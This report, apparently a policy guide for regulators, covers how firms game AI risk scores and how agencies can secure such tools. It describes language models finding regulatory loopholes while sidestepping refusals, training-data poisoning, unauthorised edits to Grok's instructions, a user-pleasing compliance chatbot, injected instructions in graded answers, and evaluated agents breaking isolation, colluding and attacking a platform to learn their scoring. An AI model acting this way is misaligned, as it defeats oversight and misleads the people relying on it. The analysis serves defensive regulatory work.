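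"Avoision" blends "avoidance" and "evasion" and refers to conduct in the grey zone between them. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply three tests: the conduct complies with the letter of the law, it runs against the law's intent, and it makes economic sense for the firm. They sort possible avoision of the EU AI Act by the part of the law that a firm would target:

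- **Scope.** The firm arranges its business so that the law doesn't apply at all. For example, it puts a person between the AI and the decision and argues that the system isn't autonomous, even if that person nearly always follows the AI's advice. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the definition.
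- **Exemptions.** The firm claims an exception meant for others, perhaps by labelling commercial work as research. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules.
- **Categories.** The firm accepts that the law applies but gets itself into a class with lighter duties. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck, which faced less burdensome environmental requirements.

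The Act makes this kind of conduct tempting. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing one AI system into compliance could cost up to €400,000. Openly breaking the law could cost €35 million or 7% of global revenue. But they found little documented avoision of the Act itself, which was still new, so their taxonomy is a list of hypotheses supported by precedents from other fields.

An agency can use the same three headings to look for weak points in its own rules. In the waste example, a plant might call its waste a by-product (scope), declare it a research sample (exemption) or split into three companies (category). Software can detect that the three companies share an address and a director. An official still has to decide whether the split defeats the purpose of the rule, because the plant may really have sold two of its production lines.

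### When gaming pays

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant sees the rule and can change his features, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. He does so only if being accepted is worth more to him than the cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it needs a rule that still works after people have changed their features in response.

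Suppose an agency gives firms a risk score from 0 to 100 and inspects those that score 60 or more. Avoiding inspection is worth €40,000 to a firm, and lowering the score by one point without reducing the real risk costs €4,000. A firm can therefore profit by lowering its score to just under 60 if it starts no higher than about 70. A firm at 65 spends about €20,000 and gains about €20,000 overall, while a firm at 80 would have to spend about €80,000, so it accepts the inspection.

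If the agency lowers the threshold to 50, firms with a true score of 60 or more no longer profit from gaming, because they would have to shave off more than ten points. But the new threshold also catches honest firms that score 50 to 59, which the agency never meant to inspect. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the lower threshold can still classify everyone correctly because these firms can shave off enough points to escape inspection. In practice, these low-risk firms would have to either pay up to €40,000 to game their scores or be inspected.

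For simple costs like these, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule. It works when the cost of a change equals the cost of the new position minus the value of the old one, as when a family with 50 books buys 50 more to impress a school that counts them. With more complicated costs, the problem becomes intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, roughly a rule that no small change would improve. These results concern the worst case, so an agency can still find a sensible threshold for a simple score. But it should be sceptical of a supplier who promises a method for making any model proof against gaming.

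The agency also won't know exactly what it costs firms to game the score. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using deliberately inaccurate estimates of what it costs spammers to change their messages. The approach did better than a standard classifier even when the estimates were far from accurate and there was only a little gaming. A rough estimate of firms' costs therefore seems better than assuming that nobody will respond to the score.

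### Companies already write for machines

The best large-scale evidence that firms adapt to software comes from US securities filings. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether companies changed their writing in response.

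The researchers used about 360,000 filings and counted a download as automated mainly when one internet address fetched the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Companies that expected more automated downloads produced filings that were easier for software to process. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected automated downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability. Downloads by people had no meaningful link to machine readability.

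That finding is harmless and probably welcome, since clear tables help everyone. The second finding is closer to gaming. In 2011, two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which investors widely adopted in their software. Companies with many automated readers then began to use fewer of the listed words than companies with few such readers. The two groups had followed parallel trends up to 2010. Negative words from an older, general-purpose Harvard dictionary showed no similar change. If the companies had been doing better, they would probably have used fewer negative words of both kinds.

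A later summary by Cao adds that the effect was stronger among companies that needed outside financing and those with a lower risk of lawsuits. Strategic classification predicts this, because the first group had more to gain from sounding positive and the second had less to lose.

The software in this study belonged to investors, and leaving out a gloomy word is legal. A company may also have a stronger motive to please investors than to please a regulator it rarely hears from. Still, the companies adapted to a publicly available method within a few years, and did so in documents they also had to file with the regulator.

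Modern language models do more than count words. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) notes that a model can take in a whole annual report at once and find a particular footnote in seconds. This makes avoiding individual words less useful, but it doesn't end the gaming. Cao's summary treats the 2018 release of the language model BERT as a second event that supports the link between machine readers and a less negative tone.

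### Rehearsal

A firm that tests its drafts on a stand-in for the regulator's model can revise a filing until it passes there. The regulator then sees only the clean final version. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that investor relations departments already test drafts of their disclosures on algorithms.

A firm doesn't need a copy of the official model to game its score. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions. An adviser with 200 clients sees 200 filings and their outcomes every year, which may be enough to build a useful imitation of the model.

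Rehearsal matters mainly because it makes gaming cheaper. If rehearsal lowers the cost of cutting a point from a firm's score from €4,000 to €1,000 in the example above, the firm can afford to cut about 40 points instead of ten, and nearly every firm could escape inspection. An inaccurate stand-in helps less. If it can be wrong by three points, a cautious firm has to aim for 57 instead of 60, and at €4,000 a point only firms scoring up to about 67 would still gain.

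Public compliance tools show how easy such practice could become. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that help companies work out which duties under the Act apply to them. The researchers also ran six invented AI systems through eight of the tools, producing 48 reports. The weaknesses they found included a lack of input validation, so a tool could base its result on unchecked claims. A company that disliked its result could change its answers and try again.

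One of the tools, a chatbot, first told a user that a system was prohibited, but changed its answer to "high-risk" when the user objected. The first answer was wrong, so the objection improved the result. But Tao and colleagues describe the change as user-pleasing behaviour, and a tool that behaves this way may also accept an incorrect objection. An authority can test for this by objecting to a correct answer without giving new facts. If the answer changes, the tool isn't ready to advise firms.

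The study doesn't measure gaming, because nobody in it tried to get an undeserved result. The tools serve companies rather than regulators, and gaming would matter much more if a regulator accepted their reports as evidence of compliance, as it might under O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal. Ten of the 12 tools covered the Act's list of prohibited practices, but only four covered its requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A favourable report from most of them would therefore be weak evidence that a system is secure.

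An authority can limit how much firms practise on its own tool by requiring them to identify themselves before they ask questions, capping the number of questions and keeping every draft they submit. If a firm asks 300 nearly identical questions about one waste stream, an inspector should call it, although the firm may just be confused. These measures do not stop a firm from practising on its own model, and banning that would also affect firms that are only looking for errors.

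### AI that searches for loopholes

AI can search a rule for gaps as well as rehearse a filing to improve it under that rule. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated sets of rules built to test how well language models find such gaps. Thirty-two come from real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed. The researchers removed the corrections and tested whether a model would find the loopholes again.

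The model reads the rule and how outcomes are scored, then writes a plan. A second model simulates what the plan would achieve. Reinforcement learning rewards the plans that achieve the most, without any instruction to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a clause that closes it, so the model has to find something else.

On average, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real authorities had closed. In a simulation of airline fares, one plan matched nine of the ten listed corrections, including those against booking a longer route and leaving at the stopover. In a simulation of drug patents, the first loopholes the model found followed the order of US reforms in 2003 and 2013. Later ones corresponded to bills Congress has not passed.

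However, much of the ability behind the 61% was there before the training. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained model for the same total number of plans, it found 54%. Some of this ability may have been memory, since the loopholes had appeared in news stories and policy documents. To check whether the results depended on real cases, the researchers also planted loopholes in rules for invented worlds. The trained model found 52% of those and the untrained one 61%. Memory of real scandals therefore can't explain everything, but planted loopholes may be easier to find than natural ones.

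Larger fines and repeated corrections did not stop the model from finding loopholes in simulations by Liu and colleagues, which should worry an authority that plans to rely on either. When they multiplied the penalties by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of them, probably because a plan that stays within the letter of the rule doesn't trigger a penalty of any size. When they extended the training from 10 rounds of corrections to 100 in five of the simulations, the model kept finding new loopholes. The later plans looked more compliant but often used the same mechanism, because many corrections had banned a particular wording or action and left the underlying gap open.

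The safeguards in commercial AI models won't necessarily prevent this either. Models often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to get the best outcome under the rules. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

The study used only simulations, in which one language model acted out the institutions and judged whether a plan matched a known loophole. Its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases, but a simulated airline or patent office doesn't investigate, negotiate or sue as a real one can. On the other hand, the main model was a fairly small open one, and a large company could use a much stronger one. The study is stronger evidence that firms can find such gaps cheaply than that they will profit from them.

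An authority can run the same search on its own draft rules before firms do. Liu and colleagues recommend this, as long as human experts check each supposed loophole. For the 20-tonne limit, a model would probably take only minutes to suggest splitting the plant, and the authority could then apply the limit to the whole site instead of to each company.

### Is an AI supervisor easier to exploit than a human one?

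The economists Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argue that it is. Their argument concerns financial supervision, but most of it applies to any regulator:

1. Firms look for the most profitable way around any rule that limits them.
2. They do this better when they can predict how the supervisor will react.
3. An AI with fixed objectives reacts consistently, whereas human supervisors vary simply because they are human.
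4. If an AI answers questions in seconds instead of days, firms can map its reactions in far more detail.
5. The usual defences are to keep the system opaque, change it constantly and make its responses partly random. The law limits all three, because rules must be transparent, fair and relatively stable.

They offer no measurements, and they acknowledge that firms can exploit human supervisors too. The fourth step is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on how the AI reasons, and it describes the kind of instant guidance that O'Keefe and Frazier propose. The third step is weaker because human inspectors often vary in ways that firms can learn. If an inspector never visits on Fridays or always skips the annexes, local firms will know. Inconsistent treatment of identical firms is also a fault, even when it makes gaming harder.

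Software can also be random, and much more thoroughly than a person. Daníelsson and colleagues expect that programming randomness into a regulator's AI would be unacceptable. That seems right for some decisions, such as granting permits, but not for choosing whom to inspect. A firm that meets the conditions for a permit should get it, and would rightly object if a lottery decided. But an inspection isn't a finding of guilt, and no firm has a right to escape one. Tax authorities already audit some returns at random.

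The agency should also keep each firm's score steady and introduce randomness afterwards, by drawing lots when it selects firms for inspection, because firms can't test their tactics against a draw that hasn't taken place. If the agency instead adds random noise to the scores it reports, a firm that can ask repeatedly will average the noise away. If the noise has a standard deviation of five points, the average of 100 independent answers is typically off by only half a point.

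The other reply is that an authority can update its AI as soon as it discovers a trick, but the updated version may have loopholes too. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe a program called EURISKO, which entered a naval war game in the 1980s. It won by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories, but the only measure that worked was telling its creator that he and his program were no longer welcome. A regulator can't send a bank or a chemical plant away. In the long SocioHack runs, each correction also led to another loophole.

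Updates help when they change what a firm must do to pass. Retraining the model on the same features with a year of new data may hardly affect the trick, while adding the disposal site's records could end it. Frequent changes also hurt honest firms, which may pass one year and fail the next on identical facts.

So the argument holds for a tool that gives every firm instant, repeatable answers, but it is much less persuasive for one that ranks firms privately and selects partly at random.

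Danielsson and Uthemann now favour more use of AI by supervisors than they did before. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they argue that private AI finds regulatory gaps faster than human overseers can respond. They want authorities to build their own AI and connect it directly to the AI of financial firms, to test how the firms' systems would react. A supervisor could learn a lot from such a link, but it would also give firms an ideal way to rehearse if they could use it to question the supervisor's system. The authority should ask the questions, and its replies should not reveal scores.

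### Comparing the remedies

The €40,000 inspection example gives a rough way to compare the main remedies. Without any remedy, firms that score up to about 70 benefit from gaming.

| Remedy | High-risk firms that still gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 50 | None | Inspections of honest firms scoring 50 to 59 |
| Use features that cost €10,000 a point to fake | Those up to about 64 | Loss of some useful but easily faked data |
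| Change models so that firms need a three-point margin | Those up to about 67 | Less predictable results for honest firms |
| Audit 5% at random and fine offenders €400,000 | Those up to about 65 | Works only against illegal gaming |
| Let the chance of inspection rise gradually with the score | None | Some high-risk firms escape by luck |

**Features that are hard to fake** are usually the best place to start. For each feature in the score, the agency can ask how a plant could change it without handling its waste more safely. A plant can easily rewrite a paragraph about its safety culture, but the weight recorded by an independent disposal site is much harder to change. Hardt and colleagues give the similar example of a spammer who can't easily remove a harmful link because the message would lose its purpose. Plants should also be able to afford to improve a feature honestly. If only an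 expensive new building lowers the score, small plants will stay at the top of the list however careful they are.

Dropping features that firms can easily fake may lower the tool's accuracy on past cases, because those features often did predict violations before firms knew the tool used them. That drop doesn't prove that the new model is worse.

**Penalties** work only if the law forbids the gaming and the agency discovers it. Suppose a firm must lower its score by five points, which costs €20,000 and gains it €40,000. If random audits reach 5% of firms and always expose the manipulation, the fine must be at least €400,000 to cancel the €20,000 profit (€20,000 ÷ 0.05). Counting the €40,000 gain that an audited firm also loses would lower the fine to €360,000, but it would roughly double if audits missed half of all manipulation. Firms just above the threshold are the hardest to deter because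 gaming costs them the least. A firm that needs to lower its score by only one point makes a profit of €36,000, so the fine would have to be €720,000 (€36,000 ÷ 0.05).

Lawful gaming carries no fine, so an audit deters the firm only by taking away what it gained from the gaming. Deterring the firm that lowers its score by five points would require auditing half of all firms. Random audits at realistic rates will not stop a plant from splitting into three, but they are still valuable for finding out what the tool misses.

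In the Systemic Risk Centre article, Danielsson and Uthemann add that penalties do not deter an algorithm. Penalties still matter to the company that runs the algorithm and sets its objective. The law must make the company responsible for any scheme its software produces, or the company will have a good reason not to ask how the software saves money.

**Random selection** can deter gaming as well as catch a few offenders, if the agency uses it to replace the fixed threshold. Suppose the chance of inspection is zero at a score of 50 and rises by five percentage points with each point, reaching 100% at 70. If a firm lowers its score by one point, its chance of inspection falls by five percentage points. That reduction is worth €2,000 to the firm, but lowering the score still costs €4,000, so no firm gains from doing it, even if it is legal.

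If firms are spread evenly between 50 and 70, this takes as many inspections as the old threshold would have taken without gaming. On average, the agency inspects three in four of the firms between 60 and 70, all of which could have escaped under the old threshold, and one in four of those between 50 and 60. But some firms above 60 escape by luck, so the agency should keep inspection certain for cases where a single failure could be disastrous.

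How steeply the chance of inspection can rise with a firm's score depends on the cost of gaming. If rehearsal lets firms lower their score by one point for €1,000, the chance of inspection must rise by less than 2.5 percentage points for each point of the score. The agency would then have to spread its inspections over a range of more than 40 points, and the score would be less useful for directing inspectors to the worst sites.

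A lottery also gives a corrupt official an excuse, because he can blame chance for leaving out a friend's plant. The agency should fix the list of firms and their chances before the draw, and an outside auditor should be able to repeat the draw afterwards. Firms can know that a lottery exists without knowing their scores. (How much of the formula to publish is a separate question.)

**Changing models** is most useful in addition to other defenses. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities run alternative AI systems from several suppliers, trained on different data, mainly so that one shared blind spot doesn't endanger the financial system. This also makes it harder for a firm to rehearse its filing, because the firm can't be sure which model will score it. For fairness, the agency should check that the models give similar scores to ordinary filings. If their scores for a filing differ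 widely, that is a good reason for a person to read it.

The waste agency could begin by applying the 20-tonne limit to whole sites and replacing the plants' own descriptions with disposal records. These changes cost little and counter the cheapest tricks. The agency could then introduce the sloping lottery, after asking its inspectors how much a plant would have to spend to lower its score by a point. Their answers will be rough, so the agency should choose a gentler slope than the calculation requires.

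## Protecting the model, its data and its suppliers

An agency insider can help a plant avoid inspection without manipulating its score. Suppose the plant scores 62 and the threshold for inspection is 60. The insider can raise the threshold to 65 on Monday, wait for the agency to choose its inspections on Tuesday and restore the old value on Wednesday. Checking the plant's report would not reveal the scheme, because nobody tampered with the report.

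Outsiders can gain similar power by stealing an account, corrupting the data a model learns from or breaking into a supplier. These attacks are harder than filing a false report, but one successful attack can change thousands of decisions or expose every firm's records.

### Stolen supervisory records

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates more than 1,000 US banks with over $16 trillion in assets, according to S&P Global. From May 2023 until February 2025, intruders could read its staff's email. They had access to about 103 mailboxes and 150,000 messages, including those of senior deputy comptrollers, as Murphy and Bleiberg (2025) reported in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year*.

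The intruders used a service account, meant for software instead of a person, that had administrator privileges. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that a Microsoft security team had noticed the account's unusual activity and alerted the agency. The OCC cut off access within a day or so, but two months later it was still working out what the messages contained. In a news release, the OCC (2025) blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings", so someone at the agency may have spotted the weakness earlier.

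Nobody has published an estimate of what the emails were worth. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks regularly send the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their own computer systems. The OCC had not said whether the stolen emails included any of these assessments. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, at least temporarily. An AI tool that depended on that information would have lost part of its input without being attacked itself.

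When EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, was breached in 2016, companies could submit test filings to check that it would process the real ones, and some of these tests contained actual unpublished earnings. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker got around the login controls and copied these files. It alleged that traders then used them ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per announcement.

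The SEC discovered the breach in October 2016, and the hacker tried to regain access the next year by posing as a member of its security staff, according to Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019). The public did not learn of the breach until September 2017, according to SecurityWeek (2020). The easiest defence would have been to keep real figures out of test filings, or to delete the files as soon as the test ended.

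### Why a merged tool is a bigger prize

The intruders who breached the OCC obtained a large number of emails, which someone then had to read. A tool that gathers the same material, indexes it and answers questions about it would save a thief most of that work. The FDA is moving toward this kind of tool by connecting Elsa to its merged data platform.

Suppose each of 1,000 firms has secrets worth $5,000 to a thief, and each attempted break-in costs the thief $1 million. If ten departments each store the records of 100 firms, each store is worth $500,000, so a break-in would lose money. If the agency merges the ten stores, the combined store is worth $5 million, and attempts are profitable on average even if only one in four succeeds.

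Merging also lets the agency put all its security staff on one system, and one well-run system may be safer than ten neglected ones. But in this example, the agency would have to raise the attacker's cost of a successful break-in above $5 million to make theft unprofitable again.

The agency can keep much of the convenience without pooling everything. A model that scores one plant needs only that plant's records and some summary figures about others. The agency can limit how many firms' files an official's account can open each day. It can also add a few fake records that no honest user has reason to open, and raise an alarm when anyone opens one. Logs of questions and answers need the same protection as the filings because they contain the same secrets. The weights of any language model trained on confidential filings also need that protection, because such models can sometimes reproduce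 passages of their training text.

### Poisoned training data

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that poisoning 0.001% of the data from which a language model first learns was enough to plant a lasting fault that made the models produce useless output. Large models might seem protected, since even a tiny share of a huge collection is a lot of text for an attacker to supply.

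*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean data. If the share had mattered most, the largest models would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as an agency's past cases.

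An earlier experiment is closer to what a supervised firm would want. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) taught models to misjudge negative texts that contained the name "James Bond". With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model got nearly all such texts wrong. Even when every poisoned example was correctly labelled, 100 of them could produce a 56% error rate.

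The version with correct labels is more worrying for a regulator, because a firm writes the text of its filing while the agency records the outcome. An adviser with 50 clients that file quarterly contributes 200 documents a year. Even if nobody intends to manipulate the model, it may learn to treat an unusual phrase as a sign of low risk if the adviser's well-run clients all use it. A badly run client can then benefit by using the same phrase.

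None of these experiments involved a regulator's model. The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, the faults they planted were simple, and the models were far smaller than today's best. The results therefore don't show that 250 filings would corrupt a risk score, but an agency can no longer assume that a few hundred bad records are harmless among millions of good ones.

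The agency can train its scoring model on figures alone, which leaves no names or phrases to exploit. If it needs the text, it should cap both the number and the percentage of training documents that come from any one adviser. After each retraining, staff can run the old and new models on the same cases and examine those whose scores changed most. This comparison will miss a fault triggered by a rare phrase unless the phrase appears in those cases.

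### When past decisions become training data

Supervised firms can also distort the outcomes a model learns from, without access to the agency's computers. Suppose 200 plants use the same adviser and 40 of them (20%) break the rules. The agency inspects 50 of the plants, which on average include 10 violators. But the adviser is good at preparing sites for a visit, so inspectors catch only 2 of the 10.

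The records now show violations at 4% of the inspected plants instead of 20%. A model trained on these records gives the adviser's clients low scores, so the next year the agency inspects only 10 of them. Those 10 include about 2 violators, and at the same detection rate inspectors would probably find none. The lack of findings then seems to confirm the low scores.

The error is worse if the agency records unvisited plants as compliant, because 2 findings among 200 plants is a rate of only 1%. The database should therefore distinguish plants that passed an inspection from uninspected plants, and record how thorough each visit was.

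Firms with good lawyers create a similar bias when they contest findings until the agency withdraws them. Some of those findings were wrong, but others were correct and too expensive to defend. If the database deletes them all, the model will learn to rate firms with good lawyers as more compliant than they are. The agency should keep the original finding with the reason for its withdrawal, and leave the case out of the training data if the facts remain disputed.

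Adding randomly selected cases to the training data corrects for the absence of plants that the tool would never have picked, but not for violations that inspectors miss on site. At least some of the random inspections should therefore be unannounced and longer than usual.

### Altered instructions and settings

Changing a language model's standing instructions is much quicker than poisoning its data. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the answers around the clock.

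About three months earlier, Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made that change without approval. Both explanations come from the company, but they are plausible, and they suggest that one person could alter the answers millions of people received.

Users noticed the May change quickly because the answers were absurd. They probably would not notice if someone told a waste agency's tool to treat missing disposal records as clerical errors.

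Reference tables are just as sensitive. If plants report liquid waste in cubic metres, the tool needs a density to convert it to tonnes. Someone who changes the density from 1.0 to 0.4 tonnes per cubic metre cuts a plant's calculated waste from 50 tonnes to 20, which puts the plant just outside a rule that covers those producing more than 20 tonnes.

An agency can catch many such changes by running a fixed set of a few hundred old cases through the tool every day and comparing its answers with the known ones. The set needs to include awkward cases, such as liquid waste and missing records. Nobody who can change the tool's settings should be able to change the test cases.

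### What the Anthropic rulings mean for buyers

An authority that relies on suppliers is exposed to their weaknesses as well as its own. The US Treasury disclosed in December 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through an outside provider. A contractor managed the OCC's email system. An honest supplier can also openly limit or withdraw a model, an issue that was contested in a US court case in 2026.

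The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude model under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk. It argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation if the company felt its "red lines" were being crossed, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. Anthropic told a court that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

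On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive.

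Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, sets out both readings in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

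A federal court in California had reached the opposite result on 27 August, about a parallel designation under a different statute. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, and permanently barred the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The judge accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless", in a passage quoted by Gellis and Masnick, in *supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

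The judges disagreed about motive, which matters much less in continuity planning than in law. If a model refuses a task, the work stops whether the supplier is hostile or principled. A chemicals regulator might find that a model won't discuss the toxic substances in a filing. The regulator should run a few hundred of its most sensitive old cases through a model before signing a contract, and again whenever the supplier releases a new version.

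Where the model runs also matters. Anthropic's statement that it had no kill switch concerned models the Pentagon had already deployed. A regulator that instead uses a model over the internet, on the supplier's computers, depends on the supplier every day. Running a fixed version on computers the regulator controls prevents the supplier from changing the model without notice, but the regulator then has to install security fixes itself.

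A regulator can also lose access to a model because of a dispute it is not part of. The measures the California court struck down included an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's own removal order allowed at most 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Using a model made by a firm the authority oversees

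The SEC oversees Microsoft and Alphabet as listed companies, and both sell AI models. A competition authority or AI regulator may be investigating the company whose model it uses to read the evidence.

The regulator's questions might show the supplier what the regulator is investigating. The supplier might make the model lenient toward its own filings, or hint that a fine would complicate the next contract. Even without a hint, the regulator might go easy on a supplier it can't replace. There is little public evidence on how often any of this happens. A model could also be unintentionally biased, for example because its developer trained it on material that describes the company favourably.

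A regulator can test a model for bias toward its supplier by taking a real filing from the supplier, replacing the company's name and products with a competitor's, and comparing the scores over many such pairs. This detects favouritism linked to names, but it would miss leniency toward a practice that only the supplier follows.

The safer rule is to keep a supplier's model away from cases about that supplier and its close competitors. For most regulators this affects only a few cases, which a second supplier's model or a person can handle. A regulator of AI companies has a harder problem because it may oversee every company that makes a good enough model. It could have models from two rival companies read each important case and have staff review the cases where they disagree, though both models might be lenient about practices common across the industry. It could also run an open model on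 its own computers, which would keep its questions private, but the model may be weaker and could still contain hidden flaws.

### Bribed and pressured insiders

A case involving the audit firm KPMG shows how valuable inside information is to a supervised party. Former employees of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, had moved to KPMG, and the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

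An inspection list is easier to steal if the AI tool computes every firm's score in advance and stores the results where many staff can see them. The agency can draw up the list as late as possible and show each inspector only their own visits. It can also compare how well firms do on announced and unannounced visits. A firm that does suspiciously well on unannounced visits may have a source inside the agency, while one that does much better than its peers on announced visits may just prepare well.

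Pressure from a superior is harder to deal with than a bribe. If a minister or agency head wants a plant left alone, the engineer who changes the threshold may see this as following orders. Asking a second person to approve the change won't help if both report to the same boss.

### Tools that test AI systems

An authority that evaluates AI systems runs them on its own computers or a contractor's, so an attack can start from inside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation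 was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

An authority running such tests should therefore protect the scoring method as well as the answer key. It should keep both on separate computers, under separate accounts, with no network connection that the system under test can open. When the test ends, the authority should stop the system and copy its answers out before grading them. It should also compare the grading code and settings with a protected copy before and after each test. Isolation failed here both among the agents and between the agents and the outside world, so the authority should have a specialist try to send a message from one test run to another before it relies on the results.

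The answers are still untrusted text. If a language model grades them, an answer can contain instructions to the model, just as a filing can.

### Controls in order of value

Separating duties is the most valuable protection because it limits the damage from a bribed official, a stolen account or a dishonest supplier. The person who changes the model should not approve the change, and whoever selects the training data should not run the final test. A service account should have access only to what its one task requires, so that someone who steals it can't read a hundred mailboxes. If each of two officials has a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given year, the chance that both are is 0.01%, provided they are independent. If one manager can pressure both, that chance may be close to 1%, so for the most sensitive changes the second official should come from another department or the public auditor.

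Next, two people should sign every change to the model, its instructions, thresholds, reference tables or training labels. A log should record the old and new values, the reason for the change, and its effect on the fixed test cases. Under these rules, the friend who raised the threshold on Monday and restored it on Wednesday would have needed an accomplice and left two entries in the log. An outside body should hold a copy that nobody at the agency can edit, and someone must read the log. In an emergency, one person can sign alone, but the change should expire after a day unless a second person approves it.

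Ordinary software with fixed rules should enforce these approvals. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that language models fit badly with the security principle that people must be able to trace what a system did, and that in some situations they should not be used. His low opinion of their ability to write code is out of date, but his argument about traceability doesn't depend on it.

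A tested fallback model ranks third because it keeps the work going after an attack or a dispute but prevents neither. It should come from a different supplier, and staff should use it for real work at least a few days a year. A score of 60 may mean different things from different models, so the agency needs to set the fallback's threshold separately, for example at the level that selects the same number of plants as the main model. The fallback needs the same protection as the main model, or an attacker can disable the main model to force the agency onto the weaker one. For a short outage, a simple formula based on waste quantities and past violations may be good enough.

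Exit terms come last because a contract doesn't stop an intruder or override a government ban, but the agency should still negotiate them before signing, when they are much easier to get. The supplier should give notice before it changes or retires a model, report breaches within a day or two, and never train on the agency's data without permission. When the contract ends, it should hand over the logs, instructions and training examples in a form that another supplier can use, and then delete its copies. The agency should also practice moving to another supplier and measure how long it takes. If the move takes nine months and the agency has only 180 days' notice, the fallback will have to do all the work for about three months.

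## Deciding how much of the tool to open to outside review

Locking down a tool also keeps out people who might find its mistakes. Karanicolas recounts that when Arkansas used an algorithm to make healthcare decisions, patients noticed errors while officials and the designers still insisted it worked as intended. But a plant that can read the waste agency's scoring formula can use it to escape inspection.

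An authority can decide separately whether to open each part of the tool to outside review. The table shows what publishing each part would give to parties that follow the rules, to critics such as researchers and journalists, and to manipulators.

| Part of the tool | Honest parties | Critics | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | Learn that the tool exists and how to object | Can test whether its use is lawful | Gain almost nothing |
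| Code | Gain little directly | Can find software flaws | Can exploit flaws until someone fixes them |
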